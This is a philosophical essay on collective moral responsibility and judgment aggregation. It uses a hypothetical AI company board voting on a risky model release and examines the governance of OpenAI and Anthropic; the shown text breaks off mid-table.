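A firm might have views without being a suitable target for blame. A guard dog has something like beliefs and aims, but we don't hold it morally responsible for biting someone. Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) proposed three conditions for holding an agent responsible. *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity* (de Haan 2022) gives the version that List and Pettit later applied to groups. The group must face a choice between options that could be good or bad, or right or wrong. It must have the understanding and evidence to judge those options morally. It must also have the control needed to choose between them.

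The seven-director firm clearly faces a choice of the right kind. Whether it can judge its options depends on how the board works. List and Pettit argue that members can propose to the group the kind of moral judgments they make in their private lives, and the group can adopt them by a vote or some other procedure. The board has done this with Q. But it also needs evidence about P, and nearly all of that comes from staff. If the people who test the model can't get a worrying result to the directors, the board can't properly judge what it is about to do.

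Control is harder, because a firm acts only through people. List and Pettit argue that the firm and the employee control the act at different levels. The firm's decision "programmes" for the result, and an employee "implements" it. If the engineer due to publish the model falls ill on release day, a colleague will do it. The firm's decision therefore explains why the model is released, whoever releases it, just as a person's decision to stand up explains why she stands without an account of what her neurons did. The firm would fail this condition if executives could release the model regardless of what the board decided.

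Meeting the three conditions shows only that blaming the firm would make sense. Pettit's main reason for blaming firms is that blaming only individuals may leave a *responsibility gap*, in which a company does something seriously wrong but each person involved has a good excuse. De Haan's example of corporate blame is BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Blaming the company adds a level of responsibility without excusing its staff.

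### Whether divided votes leave nobody to blame

In the discursive dilemma, a firm can act on a view that nearly everyone on its board rejected, which may seem to produce such a gap. Hindriks (2009), in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, argues that this reasoning is inconclusive because it neglects how we judge individuals, and in particular how much it matters that someone has misjudged the moral reasons. He proposes a method for distributing a firm's responsibility among its members.

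We can apply the general idea to the seven directors without claiming to follow his method. Suppose the board votes on P and Q and so holds back the release. Patients die who would have lived if researchers had been able to use the model, and everyone later agrees that the firm should have released it. Directors 3 to 7 can all say they thought so at the time. But if R was false, P or Q must have been false too.

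| What the firm got wrong | Directors who made the same mistake | Directors who did not |
|---|---|---|
| P: the danger was in fact small | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 |
| Q: the benefits could in fact justify it | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 |

In either case most of the board had voted for the false claim. This always happens when a premise-based procedure reaches a false conclusion, because at least one premise must be false and the board accepts each premise by a majority. Directors 3 and 4 are less innocent than their opposition to holding the release suggests, because Q passed by a single vote. If either of them had rejected it, the patients would have had their treatment.

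Suppose instead that the board votes only on R and releases the model, an attacker uses it to kill very many people, and P and Q were both true. Of the five directors who voted for the release, 3 and 4 were wrong about the danger, and 5, 6 and 7 were wrong about the ethics. So the conflict between the votes doesn't by itself leave a gap in responsibility, because somebody on the board always made a mistake that contributed to the firm's mistake. The remaining question is whether those people have an excuse.

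Directors 3 and 4 may well have an excuse if the staff's report misled them and they had no reason to suspect it. Directors 5, 6 and 7 knew of the danger, so their only possible excuse is that they were sincerely mistaken about what is right. Philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses anyone, but it would be odd if a director could escape blame for a catastrophe by showing that she had thought the victims' consent unimportant.

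### When a firm's ignorance is its own fault

A better case for a responsibility gap comes from information divided among a company's staff. One engineer might know that a safeguard fails when users write in a certain language, while an analyst in another department knows that a hostile group has begun writing to the model in that language. Neither knows what the other knows. Each tells a different manager what seems important, and the directors read a summary that mentions neither fact. Everyone has behaved reasonably, even though the staff together had all the information needed to see the danger.

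De Haan gives a reason to blame the company here. He argues that a group's ability to apply moral reasons to evidence depends on people at every level, including junior staff who notice faults that a senior manager never would. A morally competent group also has a duty to maintain that ability, and it is negligent if it lets communication between its staff and its decision-makers break down. Its ignorance then results from its own failure and doesn't fully excuse it.

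The fault can sometimes be traced to whoever designed the reporting lines. But the designer may have acted reasonably at the time, or may have retired ten years ago, whereas the company still exists and can compensate the victims and repair the channels. This also answers the objection that there is no point in blaming a company over and above its staff. But the cost of compensation will fall partly on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong, which is a reason to hold the company liable in addition to any guilty individuals, not instead of them.

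### Firms that disable their own moral judgment

If a firm is responsible only while it is capable of moral judgment, it could try to escape blame by getting rid of that capacity. De Haan describes three ways a firm could lose this capacity, on purpose or by accident.

- **Keeping moral questions off the agenda.** The seven directors could adopt a rule that they will consider only legal and commercial matters. Nobody could then propose Q.
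- **Cutting decision-makers off from evidence.** A reorganisation could leave the testing team with no way to get its findings to the board.
- **Separating moral judgment from power.** De Haan imagines an intelligence agency that sends every concern about privacy to a unit with no influence over what the agency does. A safety committee that could only write memos would be in the same position. OpenAI's committee has more power than this, because it can delay a release.

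List and Pettit considered rules that keep moral questions off the agenda. They thought few groups would adopt such rules, and that the law should require any group seeking incorporation to have procedures for making moral judgments. De Haan agrees about the law, but replies that a company can lose its moral competence long after incorporation, and that some societies will have no such law.

De Haan solves the problem by comparing the firm to a man who has himself hypnotised to rob a bank and kills a teller during the robbery. He can't respond to moral reasons while hypnotised, but we rightly blame him once he comes round, because he put himself in that state. A firm that disables its own judgment is in the same position, but its excuse is weaker, because people can always repair a firm by changing its rules, whereas a person can damage his mind permanently. De Haan concludes that no firm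 can put itself beyond blame for good.

The word "always" is doubtful. A company that has caused a catastrophe may go bankrupt before anyone repairs it, leaving no firm to blame. De Haan's argument works best for companies that survive the disasters they cause, which are not necessarily the ones that did the most harm. This gives legislators good reason to insist on moral competence beforehand, as List and Pettit recommend.

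In de Haan's account, a bad corporate culture does not count as incapacity. He imagines an investment firm full of greedy people, where anyone who raises a moral concern risks demotion or dismissal. The staff can still raise concerns, and their colleagues can refrain from punishing them, just as a law firm that never settles a case is still able to settle one. The greedy firm therefore remains fully responsible for what it does.

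Hindriks has proposed a stricter test, under which a company is a moral agent only if it has moral policies that its members accept and apply. De Haan rejects this test, arguing that Hindriks confuses having an ability with using it well, and that the test would excuse the companies that most deserve blame. This seems right about blame, but Hindriks's test is a good way to judge whether a firm *holds* a particular moral view. A firm that printed Q in its safety policy and never applied it would still be capable of moral judgment, but it would not really believe Q.

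### What an outvoted director still owes

Suppose the board votes on R and decides to release the model, outvoting Directors 1 and 2. They believe their company is about to expose the public to a serious risk of catastrophe, and that nothing could justify it. The works discussed above don't specify what the two directors should do next, but the account of how a firm comes to have moral views suggests some answers.

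The dissenting directors should at least have their dissent recorded, along with their reasons. If the minutes showed only a "no", a later reader could not tell whether they doubted the tests or objected to the gamble. The majority's reasons should be recorded too, since directors 3 and 4 voted for the release on grounds that directors 5, 6 and 7 reject. If the firm's capacity for moral judgment depends on its members supplying moral reasons, a director who falls silent after losing one vote makes the firm less able to correct itself. A record that four directors accepted Q would also give the next board a reason to reopen the matter.

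Directors 1 and 2 should also refuse to vouch for the decision. Q forbids imposing the risk, and a director who voted against the release has arguably not imposed it. That defence is much weaker if she then tells a regulator or the press that the model is safe.

The case for disclosure is strongest when the board is concealing evidence about P from people who could act on it. The public has not consented to the risk, and telling people about it is not the same as getting their consent, but it may allow them or their government to object in time. A director would normally first press the board to disclose, then go to a regulator with authority over the release. Going public is harder to justify here than in most cases of corporate wrongdoing, because a detailed account of what the model can do might help the attacker she is worried about. A disagreement about Q, however, contains no dangerous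 information, and the public has an interest in knowing that four of the seven directors thought nobody had the right to take this risk on its behalf.

Resignation has the most moral appeal to an absolutist, who may feel that staying would make her a party to the wrong. But it would not stop this release. If director 1 left before the vote, the board would still release the model by five to one, and if she left afterwards, the model would already be out. By giving her reasons publicly, she may still alert a regulator or embarrass her colleagues into reconsidering. But she should also consider how her absence would affect the next release. If the board adopts a premise-based procedure and all else stays the same, the seven directors will accept Q by four to three and hold the model back. Without her, the remaining six will split three to three, so Q will not get a majority and the firm will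 have no agreed reason to hold the model back.

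## Deciding whose moral uncertainty governs

If one director's resignation can change whether the firm accepts Q, people outside the boardroom may fairly ask why these seven directors' opinions should decide it. The executives, the shareholders and the people the model might kill also have opinions about Q.

Barrett and Schmidt raise the same problem for governments. In the theory of moral uncertainty, what a person should do depends on her own credences, but it is unclear whose credences a government should use. They describe three approaches.

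- **A particular person's credences.** We address one citizen and show her what she should want the government to do, given her own doubts. Then we start again with the next citizen, whose doubts are different.
- **Rational credences.** We ask what credences it is rational to have, whatever anyone actually believes. Barrett and Schmidt allow for a range here. It may be irrational to put much credence in a deeply racist view, but rational to divide one's credence between libertarianism and consequentialism in many different ways.
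- **Collective credences.** We treat the spread of opinion in a group as if it were one person's degrees of confidence.

Barrett and Schmidt stay neutral between the three. They also leave open how to form a collective credence and whether it should include the beliefs of everyone, every reasonable person, or only the parties to the decision.

Each approach has a version for firms. The particular person might be the chief executive. The collective might be the directors, the shareholders, or the firm itself, if a firm can have moral views and its charter records them. Or the firm could ask what a reasonable person would believe. The people in danger usually have no part in the decision, so any answer must also cover how they count.

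### How the answer changes the decision

Suppose new tests convince all seven directors that P is true, so only Q is left to argue about. Suppose also that nobody is certain about Q any more. The four absolutist directors have credence 0.9 in it, and the three balancing directors have credence 0.1, as does the chief executive. Releasing the model is worth 1 more than holding it if Q is false, and 5 less if Q is true. For someone with credence *c* in Q, the expected choiceworthiness of releasing is

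(1 − *c*) × 1 − *c* × 5 = 1 − 6*c*.

She should release the model if *c* is below one-sixth, or about 0.17, and otherwise hold it.

| Whose credences govern | Credence in Q | Expected choiceworthiness of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's | 0.1 | +0.4 | Release |
| The board's average | (4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1) / 7 ≈ 0.56 | About −2.3 | Hold |
| A reasonable person's | Say, anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6 | From +0.7 to −2.6 | Unclear |

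The chief executive and the board agree about the danger, the scores and the decision rule. They reach opposite decisions only because they use different credences in Q. (A plain average is one of several ways to combine the directors' credences.)

The size of the loss if Q is true also affects whether the board needs to settle whose credences to use. The chief executive would release the model if the loss was below 9, whereas the board's average credence would favour release only if it was below about 0.8. The two lead to different decisions only when the loss falls between those figures, so the board could check whether it does before debating whose views should govern.

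Treating the loss as finite is a simplification, since no finite score can represent a convinced absolutist's view. It is useful here only because it keeps everything else fixed while we change whose credences count.

### Executives and directors

The best argument for using the executives' credences is that executives know the most and can act fastest. People who have worked with the model for months know details that a board summary leaves out, and some of those details matter to the ethics as well as to P. They may know whether the people at risk could protect themselves, or whether a smaller release would help the same patients. If a safeguard fails on a Saturday night, somebody has to decide, before seven directors can meet, whether to withdraw the model.

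But knowing how dangerous a model is doesn't make someone a better judge of whether anyone may impose that danger on others. Executives are also self-selected, since people who firmly believe that nobody may impose such a risk are unlikely to apply to run a company that builds such models. Executives will therefore tend to have lower credence in Q than equally thoughtful people elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to whether Q is true.

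Money may also influence them. Anthropic's amended prospectus attributes more than 240 million shares, including some options and other rights, to each of seven co-founders, according to Financial Express. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. The company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but that would still leave each co-founder with about $4 billion. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, against $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These holdings and commitments give executives a reason to hope that Q is false, and people are not good at preventing their hopes from affecting their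 credences. This doesn't show that any executive's moral views are insincere.

The need to act quickly is a good reason to let executives stop or withdraw a model without waiting for the board. It is a much weaker reason to let them release one, since a release can usually wait for a meeting. Some patients may die because of the delay, but the company can end a delay, while it may be unable to undo a catastrophe caused by a release.

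Directors have the legal authority, and there are several of them, so the decision doesn't depend on one person's blind spots. Many have other careers and depend less on the success of any one model. They can also be removed if they decide badly. Their main weakness is that boards usually recruit for experience in finance, technology or government, and rarely for moral judgment. A four-to-three vote for Q may therefore reflect only who was available when a seat fell vacant.

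Under either answer, the endangered public depends on the conscience of an executive or a director. She may give great weight to the public's safety, or even to its opinions about Q, but the public cannot make her do so.

### The charter and the shareholders

A firm could instead treat its charter as the source of its moral views, which would make those views more stable. Employees may have joined because of the company's stated purpose, investors may have bought shares knowing about it, and governments may have relied on it when deciding how closely to supervise the company. If each new set of directors can substitute its own credences, none of these groups can count on that purpose to outlast the current board.

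One problem is that charters state aims rather than credences, so a board will not find a value for *c* in its public purpose and may not even find a position on Q. Charters also change. Willison (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's charter and found that the 2021 version committed the company to developing AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to "the long term benefit of humanity". The newer wording perhaps gives a cautious director more support, since a catastrophe would destroy long-term benefits above all. But neither version addresses whether a company may risk people's lives in order to improve them.

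The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company had amended its certificate of incorporation again in September 2026 and would probably do so once more before going public. Amendments allow a firm to correct its moral commitments, but outsiders can rely on a charter only if changing it is harder than changing a majority of the board.

A charter like Anthropic's at least mentions the public, since it names humanity as the beneficiary. But it gives humanity no vote, and the directors interpret it, even though it was supposed to replace their opinions.

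The best-known argument for asking the shareholders is in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017). They conclude that companies should find out what their shareholders want, for example by holding votes on policy, and pursue that. They argue that leaving a company to make as much money as it can, and its owners to do good with the proceeds, works only if the owners can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. A shareholder who worries about mass shootings would probably prefer a shop to stop selling high-capacity gun magazines over receiving the profits and donating them to a campaign for gun control.

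Their argument applies unusually well to a catastrophe, because shareholders can't use dividends to undo deaths. But it shows only that shareholders' ethical views should be weighed against their own profits, not that those views should prevail over everyone else's. Someone with a million shares has a million times as many votes as someone with one, though both are equally likely to die, and people with no shares have no vote.

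Hart and Zingales also describe "amoral drift", in which a bidder who cares only about profit can offer a premium for the shares of a scrupulous company. Each small shareholder may then sell, reasoning that her refusal alone wouldn't stop the takeover, even if most shareholders would have voted to keep the company as it was.

Shareholders, unlike the public, get a warning they can act on. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic tells investors its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to them. Someone who bought shares after reading this has little cause to complain if the board holds back a profitable model, but the people who might die if the board releases it have not agreed to that risk.

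### What a reasonable person would believe

The remaining answer is to use the credences it would be reasonable to have, whatever anybody at the firm believes. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that this approach arguably has the best philosophical grounding, because it doesn't depend on justifying a policy to any particular person. Its main attraction for a firm is that outsiders can challenge the credences it uses. A chief executive defending a release to victims' families would have to explain why a credence of only 0.1 in Q was sensible, not just say that it was hers.

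This is difficult because reasonable people differ so much. If their credences in Q run from 0.05 to 0.6, as in the table, some would release the model and others would hold it back. Somebody must also decide which credences are reasonable, and at most companies that will be the same directors or executives whose views we were trying to avoid relying on.

This approach therefore works better as a limit than as a way of reaching a decision. It would rule out a chief executive who gave Q no credence, which MacAskill and colleagues would call overconfident, but probably not one who gave it a credence of 0.1. The firm would still need someone to choose within the reasonable range.

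### What the endangered public can claim

The reasonable person is the only candidate so far that gives the public's moral views any weight of their own, as evidence of what it is reasonable to believe. Barrett and Schmidt's main argument suggests a further role for those views. They argue that morally uncertain people should give considerable, but not absolute, weight to the *public justification principle*, which says that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify that law to every reasonable person. Two of their reasons also apply to a company that is about to expose the public to a risk.

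1. If reasonable people think an act is wrong, there is a significant chance that they are right.
2. Some moral theories hold that it is bad in itself to impose something on people who reasonably reject it. Others hold that this makes no difference. No plausible theory holds that it is a good thing. So anyone who is unsure between these theories has at least some reason to avoid doing it.

Their reason for stopping short of an absolute rule also applies here. Refusing to act sometimes carries a serious risk of disaster too, and a law that some reasonable people reject may be the only way to prevent one. The patients who would benefit from the model are also members of the public, and they might reasonably reject a decision to hold it back.

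Barrett and Schmidt recommend a low bar, counting a policy as justified to someone if she could live with it. They imagine two people choosing between three laws. Each thinks one law would be great and the other person's favourite would be disastrous, but both find the third acceptable. Someone equally inclined to believe each of them should probably choose the acceptable law, even though it is certain not to be the best. For a company, a restricted release might be the acceptable option. But it would not meet the bar if many people thought it still exposed them to a danger they had a right to refuse.

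A company that gave the public a veto would be siding with the absolutist directors before holding a vote. If anyone may refuse the risk on her own behalf, then no benefit can justify imposing it without her consent, which is Q. Treating the public's objections as one consideration among others sides with the balancing directors. I doubt that any arrangement for hearing the public is neutral between the two camps, so a board should not present its choice of arrangement as merely procedural.

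### How Delaware law assigns the decision

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the state's General Corporation Law, a company's board manages or directs its business. Unless the charter or bylaws set a different rule, more than half of the directors must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present decides.

Attendance can therefore determine whose moral views govern. With P agreed, the seven directors would vote four to three to hold the model. If only director 1 and the three balancing directors attended, the board would vote three to one to release it.

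Delaware law also lets a board hand most of its powers to a committee of only one or two members. Because the law requires management only "by or under the direction of" the board, directors can leave product releases to the company's officers. If the seven directors have done so and never ask to see the decision, the company releases the model based on the chief executive's credence of 0.1, even if nobody has concluded that her moral views should prevail.

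Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors have wider duties than usual. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the application to sell shares to the public, describes a duty to balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's company has the same legal form.

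The word "balance" appears to support the balancing directors. An absolutist could reply that the duty applies only to choosing among acceptable options. A bus driver balances speed against comfort without considering whether to save time by driving through a crowd. Anthropic's stated purpose also includes the *responsible* development of AI, and the absolutist could argue that imposing a catastrophic risk on people without their consent is never responsible.

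A court would be unlikely to settle this dispute. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Holding the model would probably pass this test, and releasing it might well too. The law uses something like the reasonable person as an outer limit and lets the directors follow their own judgment within it.

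The balancing requirement gives the endangered public very little protection. Directors must weigh the interests of the people affected, but this creates no enforceable duty to them. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the requirement, and at a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, enough for an investor to sue the directors for neglecting the public's safety.

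### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's board has less freedom on safety than this general duty would allow. Under its October 2025 terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors may consider only the mission on safety matters, which excludes stockholders' financial interests and all other interests.

The same terms let the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. People who are not company directors can therefore stop a release that the directors want, which gives extra weight to whichever body is more cautious.

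What that caution means in practice depends partly on who sits on the committee. Christiano, who joined it in September 2026, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model that produces precise estimates. Neither the figures nor the rest of his statement reveals his view of Q. He also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

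The public has an indirect voice at OpenAI through the two attorneys general, who supervise charities on its behalf, though only voters in their two states elect them. This arrangement may not last. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation.

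### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic divides votes among several classes of stock, and different groups choose different directors.

| Group | What its votes control | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Election and removal of a majority of the authorised directors | Generally no vote on other stockholder matters |
| Seven co-founders (Class F) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | Cannot use this vote to elect the trust's directors |
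| Public shareholders (Class A) | One vote per share | Cannot outvote the co-founders on general matters |
| Other employees (Class E) | Certain limited matters | No vote on general matters |

The co-founders cast their 50.1% of the vote as a block, and each has one vote on how to cast it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore control the block. Hart and Zingales's proposal would mean little at such a company, because four people could decide a stockholder vote on a question like Q.

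These votes only determine who sits on the board. The board then decides whether to release or hold a model, or leaves that decision to the company's officers.

Press accounts differ on how many board seats the trust fills. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes the trust's right to elect a growing share of a seven-person board, and eventually a majority. The Tech Portal says the trust elects four of the seven. The registration statement gives the trust's directors a majority of the *authorised* seats, which means at least four on a board of seven, but they may not always be a majority of the directors present.

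For at least several months in 2026, directors appointed by Anthropic's trust were not a majority of the board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's April announcement that they had become a majority, but one of them resigned in May. The trust had not filled the seat by early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director without a conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines over Q, the moral views of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have prevailed.

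The trust is the nearest thing the public has to a representative at Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees should be independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of the company's stockholders. But sitting trustees, not the public, elect new ones. In October 2026 there were four: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn reports that a fifth had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests he acted improperly as a trustee, but the public might reasonably wonder how independent trustees can be if their next job may be at the company.

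In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi thinks that Anthropic's trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. On his reading of the filing, the co-founders and employees can together overrule it. He notes that the employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This is an unusual way to choose whose moral views count. Pledging shares may show that someone is generous, but it isn't evidence that they are right about the moral question at issue, and people with more shares can pledge more.

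The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report published by KSL. A committee of two cannot settle a disagreement about Q by majority vote. Once most of the co-founders have left and their special share has gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. That should slow any change in the board's moral views, although changing a single seat could still end a four-to-three majority.

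Anthropic differs most sharply from OpenAI in what directors may consider. Anthropic's directors have a general duty to weigh stockholders' financial interests, whereas OpenAI's must disregard them on questions of safety. Anthropic relies more on who the directors are, while OpenAI's terms depend more on restricting the reasons directors may act on. Restricting reasons excludes the considerations least relevant to Q, but it is hard to enforce because outsiders can see who elected a director but not what she was thinking.

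### The power to decide and the right to prevail

Both companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, which carries no legal penalty for ignoring it. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor and a committee may well improve what directors know about P, but they cannot determine whose credence in Q a board should use.

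The accord, the charters and Delaware law all distribute power, but they don't settle whose moral doubts *ought* to prevail. A judge's power to pass sentence doesn't entitle her to follow her own theory of punishment if the legislature has chosen another. Similarly, the seven directors may have every right to cast the votes and still have no special right for their own views on Q to prevail over those of the people in danger.

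The directors seem to have the strongest claim to make the judgment, because they answer for it and can be replaced. But they make it on behalf of others. Suppose director 5, whose credence in Q is 0.1, learns that many thoughtful members of the public accept Q. If she takes this as evidence and raises her credence to 0.3, the expected choiceworthiness of releasing falls from +0.4 to −0.8, and she should vote to hold. She might also use 0.3 while keeping her own credence at 0.1, on the grounds that the risk is not hers alone to judge.

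The second course is more troubling than the first because if all seven directors voted on their estimates of what other people believe, nobody on the board would be asking whether Q is true. Directors could also easily skew their estimates of public opinion towards the answer they want. It would be better for them to vote on their own judgment after taking other people's disagreement seriously, and to record how they took it into account.

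A board should decide whose moral uncertainty governs before it knows what that choice implies for a particular model. Otherwise a majority can appeal to the chief executive's experience when it wants to release one model, and to the public's right to refuse when it wants to withhold another.

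## Choosing a voting procedure for moral and factual judgments

If the company decides that its directors' moral views should govern, the board still needs a rule for combining seven sets of answers into one decision. No rule has every property that List and Pettit asked for, so the board must give up at least one. In the seven-director case, the choice of rule can determine whether the company releases the model. The directors voted five to two for P (serious risk), four to three for Q (no benefit can justify such a risk) and five to two against R (hold the release).

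| Procedure | Board's view of P | Board's view of Q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Accepts | Accepts | Hold |
| Conclusion-based | None | None | Release |
| In sequence: P, then R, then Q | Accepts | Rejects | Release |
| In sequence: Q, then R, then P | Rejects | Accepts | Release |
| Distance-based | Accepts | Rejects | Release |
| Quota of five votes | Accepts | None | Release |

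### Voting on the reasons or on the decision

If the directors vote only on P and Q, as in the premise-based procedure, the company holds back the release even though five of the seven would go ahead. But the board then has reasons that outsiders can examine. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* (2004) that people can contest a decision more easily when the group has publicly adopted the premises behind it.

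Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the directors vote only on R, and the company releases the model without agreed reasons. The board could ask a director in the majority to write the reasons afterwards. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen gives the example of the US Supreme Court, where the justices vote on the outcome and one member of the majority then writes the justification. He notes that the writer may be the only one who holds those reasons. On this board, any writer from the majority would have to give a reason that most directors reject.

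List calculated how often the two procedures disagree in large groups when a decision depends on two premises. If every combination of individual judgments is equally likely, they disagree in about a quarter of cases. If instead every assignment of probabilities to those combinations is equally likely, they disagree in about an eighth. In the board's case, a majority for R is also a majority for P and for Q, so with honest votes the premise-based procedure holds every model that the conclusion-based procedure would hold, and some others.

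### Voting in sequence

List also describes a *sequential priority procedure*, in which the board considers the claims in a fixed order. It votes on each claim unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, in which case it accepts that answer.

Suppose the directors vote on Q first, because the company is writing a general safety policy, and then on R, because the release date is close. Q passes and R fails. If no benefit can justify a serious risk, and the company need not hold the release, then the release cannot carry a serious risk. The board's votes on a moral and a practical question therefore commit it to denying P, a factual claim, although five directors believe P and nobody has produced evidence against it. Staff who trusted that finding might monitor the model less.

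If the board votes on P and then R, it must reject Q. If it votes on both P and Q before R, it must hold the release, as under the premise-based procedure. With these votes, the board always overrules the majority on the last claim, so whoever sets the order chooses which majority that is. List suggests giving priority to the claims that members can judge most reliably. This is a good reason to vote on P before R, because a vote to release the model is poor evidence about what an attacker could do with it.

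### Finding the nearest consistent set of views

A *distance-based rule* picks the consistent set of answers to P, Q and R that has the fewest disagreements with the directors' own answers. Each director's answer that differs from the set's counts as one disagreement.

| Possible board view | Disagreements over P | Over Q | Over R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P true, Q false, release | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
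| P true, Q true, hold | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| P false, Q true, release | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| P false, Q false, release | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

The board therefore accepts that the danger is serious, rejects the absolute prohibition and releases the model. This overturns the majority for Q, which had the narrowest margin, at one vote compared with three each on P and R.

The question decided by a narrow majority may still be the most important one. Moen notes that group members may want to give some claims more weight than others. If a disagreement over Q counted more than three times as much as one over P or R, the rule would keep Q but would then produce a tie between holding the model and denying the danger. The board cannot determine these weights from the votes.

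One director's change of view can also change the result. If director 5 became an absolutist, P and Q would each pass by five to two, and R would fail by only four to three. The rule would then overturn the vote on R and hold the release, although most directors would still oppose holding it.

### Requiring more votes

A *quota rule* accepts a claim only if it gets a fixed number of votes. Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), state how high the quota must be to rule out contradictions. Take the largest set of claims that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one of them is removed. If that set has *z* claims and *n* people vote, the quota *m* must satisfy

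*m* > *n* − *n*/*z*.

For the board, the set is P, Q and not-R, so *z* is 3 and the quota must be above 7 − 7/3, or about 4.67. A quota of five is therefore enough. Each consistent director must reject at least one of the three claims, so the seven directors can cast at most 14 votes for them, which is exactly how many they cast in the seven-director case. Passing all three would take 15.

This quota works only because the directors agree that P and Q together settle R. If the board also had to vote on that connection, *z* would be 4 and the quota would rise to six. All seven directors would accept the connection, but P, Q, R and their denials would all fall short of six votes. The company would then need a default rule, so a high quota can leave the decision to whoever wrote that rule. The company would hold the release if it may not release a model without the board's approval, but the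 executives could release it if they may go ahead unless the board objects.

### Taking a straw vote first

The procedures so far all apply a formula to the directors' votes. Pettit prefers to show the directors the contradiction and let them resolve it. In Moen's description of Pettit's proposal, the group votes, learns how everyone voted and checks whether the majorities are consistent. If they conflict, the members discuss the matter and revise their votes.

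The smallest workable revision is for one absolutist director to stop supporting Q. Directors 3 and 4 might agree to this, since they want to release the model anyway. But a later board could then cite the vote as evidence that the company accepts serious risks in return for large benefits, a view neither of them holds. Moen argues that changing one's vote need not be insincere, because a member can accept a reason as the group's without claiming to hold it herself. That seems right when she finds both reasons tolerable, but an absolutist can hardly accept on the company's behalf that it may risk people's lives for large benefits.

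The discussion is more likely to succeed if it concentrates on P, because evidence can change minds about it. If further tests convinced directors 3 and 4 that the danger was serious, everyone would accept P, and Q and R would each pass by four to three. The board's judgments would then be consistent, and it would hold the release. If the tests instead convinced two of the other five directors that the danger was small, P would fail. The board's judgments would again be consistent, and it would release the model.

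When discussion fails, Moen would fall back on the premise-based or the conclusion-based procedure. The directors will know this in advance, so those who would win under the fallback can get their way by refusing to compromise. Directors 1 and 2 can get the release held if the fallback is premise-based, and the other five can get the model released if it is conclusion-based. Moen also discusses Cass Sunstein's worry that discussion strengthens whatever view a group already leans towards, because members hear more arguments for it. On this board, that view would be release, which five of the seven directors favour at the start.

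### Which procedure is right more often

If R has a correct answer, we can ask which procedure is more likely to find it. The usual starting point is a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If every voter is more likely than not to be right about a claim, and voters err independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Bovens and Rabinowicz extended this reasoning to decisions with two premises.

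Suppose each of seven directors has a 0.7 chance of being right about P and, independently, a 0.7 chance of being right about Q. The chance that at least four of them are right about one of these claims is

35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³ + 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.874.

If both claims are true, the board holds the release under the premise-based procedure when the majority is right about each claim, which has a probability of 0.874 × 0.874, or about 0.76. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a director votes to hold only if she is right about both claims, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A majority then votes to hold the release about 48% of the time.

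The comparison changes if only one of the claims is true, in which case the company should release the model. The premise-based procedure then goes wrong if the majority accepts both the true claim and the false one, which has a probability of 0.874 × 0.126, or about 0.11. A single director accepts both with a probability of only 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so it is rare for four or more of the seven to each accept both.

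| Which claims are true | Correct decision | Premise-based: chance of being right | Conclusion-based: chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Hold | 76% | 48% |
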